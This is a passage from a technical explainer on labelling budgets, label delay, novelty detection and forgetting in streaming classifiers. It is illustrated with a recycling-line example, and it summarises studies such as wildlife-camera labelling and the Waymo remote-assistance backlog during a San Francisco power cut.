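Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tray rule has changed. Guessing on one tray has an expected cost of 0.5, which is too little to justify asking under the simple rule. But 30 black trays pass each hour, or 240 in an eight-hour shift. If the rule has changed and nobody notices, those trays will cost 2,400, so finding out is worth about 5% of that, or 120. Correcting the model would cost only 10 even if it took ten labels. Resolving a 5% doubt about one oddly torn carton is worth barely more than 0.5, because no similar cartons follow.

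The later savings from a label are hard to estimate because they depend on how many similar objects will come and how long the label stays correct. *QueryMarket* (2026) estimates a label's usefulness from the model's uncertainty, weighs it against the label's price, and steadily reduces the influence of older data on the model.

### Asking or guessing without feedback

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) studies this choice mathematically. For each input, the system either asks an expert, who is always right, or guesses and never learns whether it was correct. In the paper's experiments, the reward is 1 for a correct guess, −1 for asking and −10 for a wrong guess. If a guess is wrong with probability p, its expected reward is 1 − 11p, so guessing is better than asking when p is below 2/11, or about 18%. This limit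 is higher than the earlier 10% because asking also gives up the reward for a correct guess.

They measure regret, the gap between what the system earns and what an oracle that knew every label would earn:

regret after T inputs = T × reward for a correct guess − expected total reward

Their most cautious method uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. On a single feature, it is the interval from the lowest point to the highest. Suppose the expert has labelled cartons with a gloss of 0.10 and 0.35, and cans with 0.60 and 0.90. The system labels an object at 0.20 "carton" without asking, because it lies between two known cartons. It asks the expert about an object at 0.45, and if the answer is "carton", the carton interval extends to 0.45.

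This rule never makes a mistake if each class fills one convex region and the regions don't overlap. All its regret then comes from questions. With one feature and N classes, Réveillard and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is at most

2N × ln(T + 1)

For ten classes, that is 138 questions in the first 1,000 objects and 276 in the first million. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

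With d features, the bound on regret grows as (log T)ᵈ, assuming that objects arrive from every part of the feature space. The bound is not very informative until T is exponentially large in d, because random points fill very little of a high-dimensional space. With the hundreds or thousands of features a neural network produces, the rule would send nearly every object to a human for labelling. For shorter streams, a second method requests labels until it has located the centre of each class, then always guesses the class with the nearest centre. Its regret is proportional to N log N, but only if the classes are equally common and form compact, well-separated clouds.

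The practical version guesses an object's class when the object is much closer to one hull than to any other. The designer sets a threshold τ, between 0 and 1, for the ratio of the two smallest distances. With τ at 0.5, an object at a distance of 1 from the cartons and 4 from the nearest other class counts as a carton, because the ratio is 0.25. Réveillard and colleagues have no regret bound for this version, but they tested it on sorting Quora questions into 1,103 groups. It had lower regret than three alternatives, although the researchers chose the best threshold for each tunable method after seeing the results.

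All these guarantees assume that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. The hulls then only grow, old labels stay correct, and label requests become rarer. If cans turn matte, many of them may fall outside the hulls, and the system has to start requesting labels again. A change in the tray rule is worse, because black trays still fall inside their old hull. The system keeps predicting the old class, and without feedback it cannot detect the error.

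Réveillard and colleagues point out that an opponent who chose the inputs could make regret grow in proportion to T. In the gloss example, the opponent would send an object at 0.475, halfway between the known cartons and cans, and then keep choosing the midpoint of the remaining gap. The system would have to ask a human for a label or risk an error nearly every time. Yang's *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution* proves bounds for a case in between, where the inputs drift but the correct label for each input stays the same. Those bounds could apply to the matte cans but not to the trays.

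### Wildlife cameras in Mozambique

Miao and colleagues trained a network on pictures from Gorongosa National Park and applied it to 623,333 later pictures from the same sites. They used the energy score to select difficult or unfamiliar pictures, 21.3% of the total, for people to label, and kept the network's labels for the rest. At the speed they estimate for an expert, this reduces the work from about 125 working days to 27.

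Two experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen labels that the system had accepted, and 88.6% were correct. At that rate, about 56,000 of the accepted labels were wrong. The method reuses accepted labels for training, so Miao and colleagues recommend repeating such random checks to stop errors from spreading.

The training data contained no African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced to the park, or leopards, which had returned on their own. The system flagged 20 of the 24 wild dog pictures and 4 of the 5 leopard pictures. Sending people the same share of pictures chosen at random would have caught about five wild dog pictures and one leopard picture. These samples are small, but in an earlier test the system also flagged 75.7% of the pictures from new categories.

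In that test, the updated model averaged 77.2% accuracy over 41 categories, compared with 75.8% for ordinary retraining with human labels for every picture. It also used a technique that helps with rare species, so the choice of which pictures to label doesn't explain the whole result. On the recycling line, checking a 21.3% share would mean checking 213 objects an hour, more than ten times what the staff can manage.

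The earlier *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (2017) estimated more optimistically that a network could process 99.3% of its pictures as accurately as volunteers, who were right 96.6% of the time. But three quarters of those pictures contained no animal, and the estimate covered only one dataset.

Later deployments set the threshold differently. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 camera-trap studies, 35% of which reported field use. One Arctic workflow accepts labels above 0.9 confidence, which matches the threshold for a 10-to-1 cost ratio if confidence is accurate. A European classifier lets users set the threshold because users disagree about which errors matter more. The need for labels also varies by site. Without local training, BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of the 546 cameras that Jeon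 and colleagues studied, but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162.

### A fault detector that queried 3.4% of its inputs

In *Hybrid Active-Online Learning Framework for Label-Efficient Concept Drift Adaptation*, Ali, Prilepsky and colleagues (2026) describe a fault detector for optical networks that was trained on faults that build up slowly and then had to learn sudden ones. They report that, with labels for only 3.4% of the stream, it matched a fully supervised model.

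The 3.4% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers 363 labels on a stream that Ali and colleagues extended with synthetic faults, made by adding a little noise to real ones. On the original stream, the system used 193 labels (2.4% of inputs). Its accuracy over the last 500 inputs was 77%, and its AUROC was only 59%. It reached 100% accuracy only in the synthetic part, where faults became the majority, so a model that always predicted "fault" would also have done well.

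Ali and colleagues chose the query threshold using results from this same stream, and they did not compare their rule with random queries. Oddly, they also write that the system requests a label when the gap between the two class probabilities is above the threshold, which would select confident predictions instead of uncertain ones.

### Mistakes, disagreement and fatigue

The system should ask for labels less often when labellers make mistakes. If staff mislabel 5% of the objects they check, the expected cost of a label rises from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the system should ask only when p is above 15%. If they mislabel 20% of doubtful objects, the threshold rises to 30%. McEwen and colleagues note that the inputs uncertainty sampling picks are often the hardest for people too. Experts take longer to label them and sometimes have to skip them.

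Asking several people helps if their mistakes are independent. If three people are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, but at three checks per object, 20 checks cover fewer than seven objects. In *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, at least 12 volunteers looked at each picture. The researchers accepted a species if 66% of the volunteers reported it, and discarded pictures with too much disagreement unless an expert had labelled them. Discarding disputed pictures may be reasonable when counting mammals, but on the belt it could remove the new cups.

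*Man versus machine*, which found a classifier more accurate than people on wildlife pictures, lists fatigue, boredom and rushing among the sources of human error. Labels suggested by a model reduce the work, and in *An Ecologist‐Friendly R Workflow for Expediting Species‐Level Classification of Camera Trap Images*, checking them took about 34% of the time needed to label by hand. But a tired person may accept a wrong suggestion, so people should do some checks without seeing the model's answer.

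A new class is even harder to label, because the labeller has to notice that no existing name fits. If the screen offers only existing classes, staff will probably label a compostable cup "clear plastic cup". A "none of these" button lets them report the cup, but two people may then type different names for it and create two classes. Some labels in the Gorongosa pictures were only as specific as "unknown antelope" or "unknown bird". Showing staff a group of similar objects, as OW-CLIP does, gives them more evidence and lets them agree on one name.

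### Large models as labellers

A large model can label every flagged object without fatigue, and on some tasks it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), people and GPT-4o mini labeled answers to mathematical problems as correct or incorrect. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people and two newer models classified 127 apparent errors by vision-language models as the fault of either the model or the benchmark.

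| Task | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematical answers | GPT-4o mini and people | 90.9% to 94.8% |
| Examining apparent errors | GPT-5.4 and the majority of three people | 88.2% |
| Examining apparent errors | Claude Opus 4.6 and the majority of three people | 84.3% |
| Examining apparent errors | Pairs of people | 86.6% to 92.1% |

Agreement with human labels is only a rough guide to accuracy, because people make mistakes too. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases where the best models disagreed with human labels, and many turned out to be human errors. Miao and colleagues found the same with animals, where experts sided with the network in most of the confident disagreements they re-examined. But *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models on 20 language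 tasks in which the models' labels matched non-experts' labels better than experts' labels.

No model had to name unfamiliar packaging in these tests. A model given that task could also misread the picture, which was the main source of errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Under the cost rule, a large model could be a better labeller than staff even if it is less accurate. If each of its labels costs 0.01 and staff make errors 5% of the time, the model is cheaper as long as its error rate is below about 15%. That comparison counts only the objects being labelled, not the effect of wrong labels on the classifier. If the model calls every compostable cup plastic, the classifier will learn the same mistake from hundreds of consistent labels.

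Asking a second model may not reveal the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when the models are more accurate. Two models with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If three models are each right 90% of the time and share all their mistakes, their majority vote is right only 90% of the time, compared with 97.2% for three equally accurate people whose mistakes are independent.

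People looking at the same photograph can share mistakes too, but staff at the plant can pick up the cup and read the mark on its base. A large model could label the flagged objects while staff inspect a random sample by hand, including some where the model and the classifier agree.

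## What label delay costs and how to work around it

People and large models can label only a limited number of objects per hour. A new class adds more flagged objects, which can push the number of labeling requests past that limit.

### How a new class creates its own queue

Suppose the plant hires a full-time labeller who can handle 60 objects an hour. While the belt carries only known kinds, the novelty detector flags 5% of the 1,000 objects that pass each hour, or 50, and the labeller keeps up. Then compostable cups grow to 10% of the stream. The detector now flags 80 of the 100 cups and 45 of the 900 known objects, or 125 an hour. The backlog grows by 65 an hour, so after four hours 260 objects are waiting, and the next object flagged will wait 4 hours and 20 minutes.

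Far fewer cups would be enough to start a queue. Each percentage point of cups adds 7.5 flags an hour, so the labeller falls behind once cups exceed about 1.3% of the stream. Waits get longer even before that, because flags arrive unevenly. If arrivals and labelling times both vary at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = a / (c · (c − a))

where a is the number of flags an hour and c is the number the labeller can handle. At 50 flags an hour the average wait is 5 minutes, but at 59 it is 59 minutes.

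The backlog also remains after the model has learned the new class. If that happens after four hours and flags return to 50 an hour, the labeller can clear only 10 queued objects an hour, so a backlog of 260 takes 26 hours. About 166 of those objects are cups, which the updated model can now recognise. Scoring the queue again and removing the cups would leave about 94 objects, which would take about nine hours to clear.

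### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis produced a queue like this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

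Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that some signals had failed by noon without causing its cars notable trouble. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the queue.

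According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three cars hindered emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

Two months later, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). One assistant for every 43 cars can be enough when the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many of them need help with the same problem at once. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company can add assistants to match demand, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

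Waymo also reduced the number of requests its cars send. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dead signals rise suddenly, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. The plant could similarly group the flagged cups and show the labeller ten an hour instead of all 80. The total would then fall to 55 objects an hour, within the limit of 60.

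### What late labels cost

Late labels also mean that the model trains on a stream that has since changed. Botos, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, measured the effect on accuracy. At each time step of their experiments:

1. A batch of 64 or 128 new images arrives, and the model classifies it.
2. The labels for the batch from d steps earlier arrive.
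3. The model trains on the data it has so far, using a fixed amount of computation.

The basic method ignores images that have no labels yet and trains on the newest labelled batch together with a random batch of stored older examples. Every method gets the same amount of computation on a given dataset, measured in backward passes, which calculate how to change the network's weights.

CLOC contains 39 million photographs, which the model must match to 712 places. CGLM contains 430,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks. The other two datasets are the satellite pictures and school portraits that Yao and colleagues used. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream.

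| Dataset | No delay | d = 10 | d = 50 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 20.3% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| CGLM | 24.1% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| Satellite pictures | 63.0% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| School portraits | 97.0% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 63.0% |

On CLOC, a delay of 100 steps lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and a delay of only ten steps caused just over half of that loss. The photographs span 2007 to 2014, so ten steps cover about two hours on average. Such a large loss is better explained by pictures of the same class arriving in bursts, a possibility Botos and colleagues mention, than by drift in the usual sense, because places hardly change in two hours. A model that gets labels immediately can do well by repeating recent ones, but even a short delay prevents this. The belt has bursts too, such as 50 identical trays from one canteen.

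The 34-point loss on the portraits is also partly due to the short stream. It has only about 260 steps, so with a delay of 100 the model had no labels for more than a third of it and could only guess. The portraits are more useful for studying recovery time. When men's hairstyles changed around 1970, accuracy dropped at every delay. With labels three years late, the drop was deeper than with no delay but lasted about as long. With delays of 17 or 34 years, recovery took longer.

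More computation doesn't reliably make up for late labels. In a separate set of runs with a delay of 100 steps, accuracy on CLOC ended between 9.3% and 9.6% at every level of computation tested. On CGLM, twelve times as much computation raised accuracy from 3.4% to 12.8% with the delay and from 4.5% to 22.2% without it.

### Training on pictures before their labels arrive

The newest pictures show what the stream looks like now, even without labels. Botos and colleagues tried three established ways to use them:

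- In pseudo-labelling, a slowly changing copy of the model guesses the labels, and the model trains on those guesses.
- In self-supervised learning, the model trains on a task that needs no labels, such as giving two altered versions of a picture similar features.
- In test-time adaptation, a temporary copy of the model adjusts to the newest pictures before it classifies the next batch, often by making its predictions more confident.

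The table shows accuracy with a delay of ten steps. It also includes the paper's own method, which replays stored examples similar to the newest images.

| Method | CLOC | CGLM | Satellite pictures | School portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for labels | 15.8% | 16.3% | 60.5% | 92.0% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 14.5% | 13.4% | 58.1% | 92.2% |
| Self-supervised learning | 14.6% | 14.0% | 58.2% | 92.0% |
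| Test-time adaptation | 11.9% | 10.3% | 48.5% | 92.2% |
| Replaying similar examples | 17.3% | 24.1% | 64.0% | 92.1% |
| No delay | 20.3% | 24.1% | 63.0% | 97.0% |

The first two methods did worse mainly because they need two backward passes where ordinary training needs one, so they can make only half as many updates with the same computation. When Botos and colleagues compared self-supervised learning with waiting at an equal five updates per step, on the first tenth of CLOC, the best self-supervised method reached 9.6% and waiting reached 7.5%. The unlabelled pictures were therefore useful, but not useful enough to justify twice the computation. Self-supervised learning might still be the better choice for a sorting line with computing power to spare.

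The computation that test-time adaptation needs doesn't explain its poor results. On the satellite pictures, it used only one of the 16 updates at each step, yet accuracy was 12 points lower than with waiting for labels. Botos and colleagues suspect that these streams break the assumptions behind such methods. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that making a model more confident in a wrong prediction strengthens the error, as when a system trains on its own mistakes.

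### Replaying similar examples

Their own method trains only on true labels, but uses the unlabelled pictures to choose which stored examples to train on. The model predicts a class for each new picture, then draws at random from the stored examples whose true label is that class, favouring those with features most like the new picture's. If the model classifies 40 of the latest 100 objects as food trays, about 40 of the next 100 training examples will be trays, mostly ones that resemble the new pictures. Comparing features adds very little computation, because the system saved them when it first classified each picture.

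The benefit depends on the dataset and the delay:

share of loss recovered = (accuracy with the method − accuracy when waiting) / (accuracy with no delay − accuracy when waiting)

On CGLM, the method recovered all of the lost accuracy at a delay of ten steps and 87% at 100. On CLOC, it recovered 33% at ten steps and 16% at 100. On the satellite images, it recovered 140% at ten steps and 45% at 100.

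A recovery of 140% means that the method also fixes something other than delay. Another experiment suggests that this other problem is the basic method's overfitting to the most recently labelled batch. On CGLM with a delay of ten steps, replacing that batch with random stored examples raised accuracy from 14.8% to 18.4%, and replacing it with similar examples raised it to 23.3%. The model in the "no delay" row also trains on its newest batch, so a different model with immediate labels might do better. Full recovery on CGLM therefore doesn't prove that the delay no longer reduces accuracy.

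The method did less well on CLOC partly because similar pictures can come from different places. It is hard to tell where a close-up of a flower was taken, so a similar close-up from the store may have a misleading label.

On the recycling line, replaying similar examples should help most when the mix of known objects changes. It would help little with a new class such as compostable cups, because if the model classifies them as plastic, it will train on stored plastic cups. After the change to the black-tray rule, the model would train on old trays whose labels are now wrong.

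### Guessing labels where nothing has changed

A guessed label is safer in parts of the stream that have not drifted. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency*, look for these stable regions by comparing the average features of older and more recent objects near each new one:

drift index = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] · (c₁ − c₂)ᵀ C⁻¹ (c₁ − c₂)

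Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of older and recent objects in the region, c₁ and c₂ are their averages, and C is the covariance matrix. Suppose a region contains 50 older and 50 recent cans, and gloss has a standard deviation of 0.1. The index is 1 if average gloss fell from 0.80 to 0.78, and 25 if it fell to 0.70. With a single feature and no drift, the index exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the region counts as stable in the first case but not the second.

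Their system, DUST, guesses a new object's label by a vote among nearby clusters of labelled objects. It trains on the guess at once if the winning class has a large enough share of the vote:

share needed = K^(index / critical value − 1)

K is the number of classes, and the critical value is 3.84 in this example. With ten classes, the winning class needs 10% of the vote if the index is zero, 32% if the index is half the critical value and 100% if it equals the critical value. If the index exceeds the critical value, DUST doesn't train on the guess. When true labels arrive, it trains on all of them, then trains again on those from stable regions.

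Zhong and colleagues tested DUST on 22 synthetic streams and 11 real ones, with each label arriving 1,000 objects late. The table shows average accuracy with an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of Hoeffding trees.

| Streams | Waiting for labels | DUST | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 83.48% | 84.10% | 86.86% |
| Real | 61.99% | 63.18% | 78.88% |

DUST recovered about 18% of the loss on the synthetic streams and 7% on the real ones. Nearly all of the gain on real streams came from the guessed labels, since accuracy fell to 62.03% without them. These results are compatible with the poor results Botos and colleagues got from pseudo-labelling, because DUST uses only selected guesses and Zhong and colleagues didn't give every method equal computation. On one of the two datasets for which they plotted running times, DUST was among the slowest.

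It is less clear that finding stable regions explains the improvement. In one test of the drift index, the input distribution stayed the same and only the boundary between two classes moved. The geometry of that stream implies that the move left 84% of objects unaffected. Roughly 80% of the objects that the index classified as stable were stable, so calling every object stable would have worked about as well. Like any test based only on inputs, the index would also treat the region around the black trays as stable, and DUST would train twice on their outdated labels.

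Gradual drift is another weakness of DUST. While matte and glossy cans share the belt, the average may move too little to raise the index, and DUST may keep guessing labels from the old data. Its gains under gradual drift were statistically significant with only one of three classifiers. Zhong and colleagues also recommend lighter methods for real-time use with more than 100 features, so a camera system would probably have to compress its network's features before using DUST.

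MIPLOSC, an earlier method from the same group, uses guessed labels only near the centre of a class. Zhong, Song and colleagues explain in *Addressing Intermediate Verification Latency in Online Learning* that it accepts a guess only if the nearest five to nine clusters all belong to one class. If a true label later contradicts a cluster, MIPLOSC generates artificial examples nearby with the correct label and trains on them.

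MIPLOSC beat waiting on nine of ten streams. Its advantage was statistically significant in adaptation periods but not in stable ones. However, Zhong and colleagues defined adaptation periods as those in which waiting did much worse than having no delay, which makes almost any alternative to waiting look better in those periods.

### Requests that are still pending

Label delay also affects which objects the system selects for labelling. Suppose the model classifies a crushed white scrap with low confidence, so the system sends it to the staff. Until the label arrives, the model's confidence on similar scraps stays just as low, so the system sends those too. With 20 checks an hour and a two-hour delay, it could use 40 checks on these scraps when one label might have been enough.

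Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, avoid this by guessing the pending labels. For each object awaiting a label, their method takes a vote among its three nearest labelled neighbours. It temporarily treats the winner as the object's label, updates the classifier, and only then decides whether the next object is worth a request. Neighbours that arrived closer in time count for more:

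weight = exp(−λ · (difference in arrival time)²)

With λ at 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a neighbour 60 steps away has more than 400,000 times the weight of one 70 steps away, so the most recent neighbour usually decides the label.

Castellani and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that needs to know the delay in advance. On nine streams with varying delays, theirs did consistently better, even when they gave the earlier method the correct average delay. When they gave it a wrong one, its accuracy fell by a further 0.87 points on average. A plant would rarely know the delay beforehand, since it depends on the length of the queue.

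### Using more labels after a drift alarm

A fixed label budget gives a quiet hour as many labels as the hour after a change. Castellani and colleagues instead raise the budget to four times its normal level when a drift detector signals a change. They then cut it to half the normal level until the average over 1,000 steps is back to normal. With a normal budget of 5%, the system may request labels for 20% of objects for 143 steps, then 2.5% for 857 steps:

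0.20 × 143 + 0.025 × 857 ≈ 28.6 + 21.4 = 50, or 5% of 1,000

This schedule was significantly better than a constant budget across the experiments. On some streams, a 5% budget gave about the same accuracy as labelling everything. The best setting tried had the shortest and most intense burst, so an even shorter burst might have done better.

On the recycling line, the normal budget is 2%. The rule would allow about 11 checks in the first nine minutes after an alarm and about nine in the following 51 minutes. The short-term rate of 80 checks an hour would be too fast even for a labeller who handles 60, so a small queue would form when the plant wanted the extra labels quickly.

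The alarm also has to come soon after the change. On one synthetic stream, ADWIN, which monitors errors on labelled objects, worked well only with a label budget above 25% and a delay below 200 steps. The plant is far outside both limits, because it labels only 2% of objects and each label arrives two hours, or 2,000 objects, late. Castellani and colleagues therefore used a label-free detector based on the Hellinger distance, but such a detector would never trigger extra checks after a change to the tray rule.

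If real drift starts during the 857 steps after a false alarm, the system begins responding to it with half its usual budget. Seven of the nine streams contained a single drift that the researchers had added, and they leave repeated and continuous drift to future work.

### What to do with an object in the meantime

The belt keeps moving while labels are pending, so the system has to act on each flagged object before its label arrives. It can use the predicted class anyway, abstain and divert the object to a holding bin, or apply a safe default, such as sending the object to residual waste. If it has found a group of similar objects, it can also give them a provisional class.

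The best choice depends on how many of the flagged objects are new. Suppose the loss is 10 for a sorting error, 3 for holding an object and sorting it later, and 4 for throwing it away, and the classifier correctly classifies 80% of the known objects it flags.

| Action for flagged objects | Cost per hour, no cups (50 flags) | Cost per hour, cups at 10% (125 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the predicted class | 100 | 890 |
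| Send to residual waste | 200 | 500 |
| Hold for a labeller | 150 | 375 |

Before the cups arrive, using the predicted class is cheapest. Once they make up 10% of the stream, it is by far the most expensive option, and holding objects is cheapest. But held objects then accumulate at 65 an hour, so a bin with room for 200 would fill in about three hours. The plant needs a second rule for when the bin is full, such as sending further flagged objects to residual waste. Masud and colleagues address the same problem by limiting how long ECSMiner may postpone a decision.

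Abstaining can also cause harm. A car that waits at a junction for an answer blocks everybody behind it, and Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections during the power cut. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and park, which is a safer default. An operator can sometimes apply the default before any requests arrive. In November 2026, Waymo announced a pause in its Bay Area rides ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

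A provisional class is useful once enough similar objects have arrived to form a group. The system could call the cups "new kind A" and send them to their own bin. If it recognises 80 an hour, the bin holds 320 after four hours, and the labeller can name them all at once. Until then, the system should keep the provisional label out of the classifier's training data, because if the group contains more than one kind of object, the classifier would learn to treat them as a single class.

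The labeller should also check more than a few objects before naming the bin. If 10% of its contents are torn plastic cups, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 30 reduces that chance to about 4% and takes half an hour to check.

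## Updating the classifier without losing old classes

Once labels arrive, retraining on every stored example would teach the model to recognize the compostable cup, but this is more work than is needed for a holiday week. After a change to the tray rule, retraining on every stored example would also teach the model outdated labels.

### Matching the remedy to the change

When only the class frequencies change, the plant can correct the predictions without any training:

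new score for class k = old probability of k × (new frequency of k / old frequency of k)

The system then divides the scores by their sum to turn them back into probabilities. Suppose a crushed object gets 0.6 for "drinks can" and 0.4 for "carton", and that cans have fallen from 20% of the stream to 10% while cartons have risen from 10% to 20%. Halving the first score and doubling the second gives 0.3 and 0.8, which become probabilities of 27% and 73%, so the prediction changes to "carton". The plant's random checks can supply the new frequencies.

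| Change | Remedy | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|
| More cartons, fewer cans | Re-weight the probabilities | Keep them all |
| Cans turn matte | Train on matte cans too | Keep glossy cans while shops still sell them |
| Black trays become residual waste | Relearn the boundary | Relabel the black trays or delete them |
| Compostable cups arrive | Add an output or a class mean | Keep them all and add the cups |
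| The December mix returns | Restore last December's model | Bring back the ones saved with it |

Restoring a saved model avoids the errors it would make while relearning. If accuracy starts at 85% when the December mix returns and climbs steadily to 92% over ten hours, it averages 3.5 points below 92% over 10,000 objects, which means about 350 extra errors. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) derives a similar rule for models with fixed weights that read stored examples alongside each new input. Under certain conditions, the benefit of a stored state equals the relearning it avoids, so learning curves measured before deployment can indicate whether to store it.

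### What the update methods store and cost

| Method | What it stores | Work per update |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The latest labelled objects, such as 1,000 | Training on the window |
| Replacing the worst ensemble member | Several models, such as six | Training one model on the newest chunk |
| Nearest class mean on a frozen network | One average and one count per class | One short calculation per label |
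| Fine-tuning with replay | The current model and a sample of old examples | A few passes over new and stored examples |
| Full retraining | Every labelled example | Training from the beginning on all of them |

A sliding window discards old labels on a fixed schedule. At 20 labels an hour, a window of 1,000 labels covers 50 hours, so labels from before the tray rule change outnumber those from after it for about 25 hours. A class that makes up 1% of the stream has only about ten examples in the window, and a class that does not appear for more than 50 hours has none.

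An ensemble such as ECSMiner's keeps older knowledge for longer, but it must run all six models for every prediction, and a new class can be outvoted. If the older models all vote for "clear plastic cup", a simple majority vote recognises the compostable cup only after four of the six models have learned it. With chunks of 2,000 objects, that takes eight hours plus the label delay.

The nearest-class-mean method assigns an object to the class whose average features are closest. Each new label moves one average:

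new mean = old mean + (features of the new object − old mean) / n

n is the number of examples in the class, including the new one. With 1,000 features, the means of eleven classes take up only 11,000 numbers. Adding compostable cups leaves the other ten means unchanged, although some plastic cups may now lie closer to the new mean than to their own. The means respond slowly to drift, so after 900 glossy cans, 100 matte ones move the mean only a tenth of the way toward the matte average. Replacing 1/n with a fixed step of 1/50 would move it 87% of the way.

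A frozen network can't learn new features, so a class mean won't help if the network discards the sheen that separates the two kinds of cup. Updating only the last step is often still worthwhile. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this on monitors that predict when a robot will fail. On all five simulated test suites, refitting only the final layer ranked failures better than resetting the monitor after each detected drift, by 0.024 to 0.082. On recorded runs of real robots, refitting the final layer also did better than a full reset and retraining, though those comparisons were exploratory.

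The plant can retrain on all its data, because 20 labels an hour add up to only about 175,000 a year. But *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model can forget an earlier task even when it trains on all the earlier data, and that learning the tasks with the clearest signal first can help prevent this. In the wildlife-camera study by Jeon and colleagues, plain retraining on all past pictures made the original model much worse.

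### How fine-tuning erases old classes

Training reduces a loss, which for most classifiers is −log P(right class). Each step changes the raw score of class k in proportion to

1 − P(k) if k is the right class, and −P(k) if it is not

Suppose the plant adds an eleventh output and trains only on compostable cups. For one of these cups, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "clear plastic cup" and 0.05 to "compostable cup". The training step raises the compostable score by 0.95 units and lowers the plastic score by 0.90. The next cup shifts the scores in the same directions, and the training batch contains no plastic cups to counteract the change.

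Plastic and compostable cups share most of their features, so training on compostable cups also changes the scores of plastic ones. A plastic cup might start with raw scores of 8 for "plastic" and 3 for "compostable". If training lowers the first by 3 and raises the second by 3, the scores become 5 and 6, and the cup goes into the wrong bin. Some objects from other classes are also misclassified as compostable, because training raises a constant that the network adds to every object's compostable score.

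An update could raise accuracy on the new cups from zero to 98% but lower accuracy on the other ten kinds from 92% to 60%. If the cups make up 10% of the stream, overall accuracy would then fall from 82.8% to 63.8%.

In *Continual Novelty Detection*, Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) measured forgetting in a network that learned 200 classes of small photographs in ten stages of 20. With plain fine-tuning, average accuracy was 38.0%, and the network lost an average of 36.5 percentage points on earlier classes. Learning without Forgetting, which also trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs on the new pictures, reached 69.4% and lost only 3.5 points, without storing any old pictures.

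In both cases, however, the researchers gave the network the group of 20 classes each picture came from, and that information isn't available for pictures from a camera over a belt. Without it, replaying 25 stored pictures per class gave 26.2% accuracy and 24.7 points of forgetting. Replaying 50 per class gave 32.1% accuracy and 14.2 points of forgetting.

### What replay changes

Replay mixes stored examples into each batch. If they make up a share r of it, then

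update = (1 − r) × average push from new examples + r × average push from stored examples

Replay corrects most strongly where forgetting has already started. Suppose training has begun to damage the plastic class, so that a stored plastic cup now gets a probability of 0.7 for "compostable cup". Replaying that cup pushes the compostable score down by 0.7, while a new compostable cup that the model recognises with a probability of 0.9 pushes it up by only 0.1. With r at 0.5, the net push is 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.30.

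The best share of replayed old data is a compromise between retaining what was learned earlier and learning new things. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) varied the replay frequency for robots learning one task after another and measured how later training changed the scores on earlier tasks. Those scores fell by 21.1 points at a frequency of 0.05 and by 8.8 at 0.1, but rose by 1.5 at 0.2 and by 8.7 at 0.5. At 0.5, however, the robots learned new tasks less well. The best share for a classifier may be different.

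Replay also creates a problem for a class with few examples. When training has fully converged, the upward and downward adjustments to each class's constant cancel out, so the model's average probability for a class across the training pictures equals that class's share of those pictures. With 50 compostable cups among 5,050 pictures, the average probability for compostable cups is about 1%.

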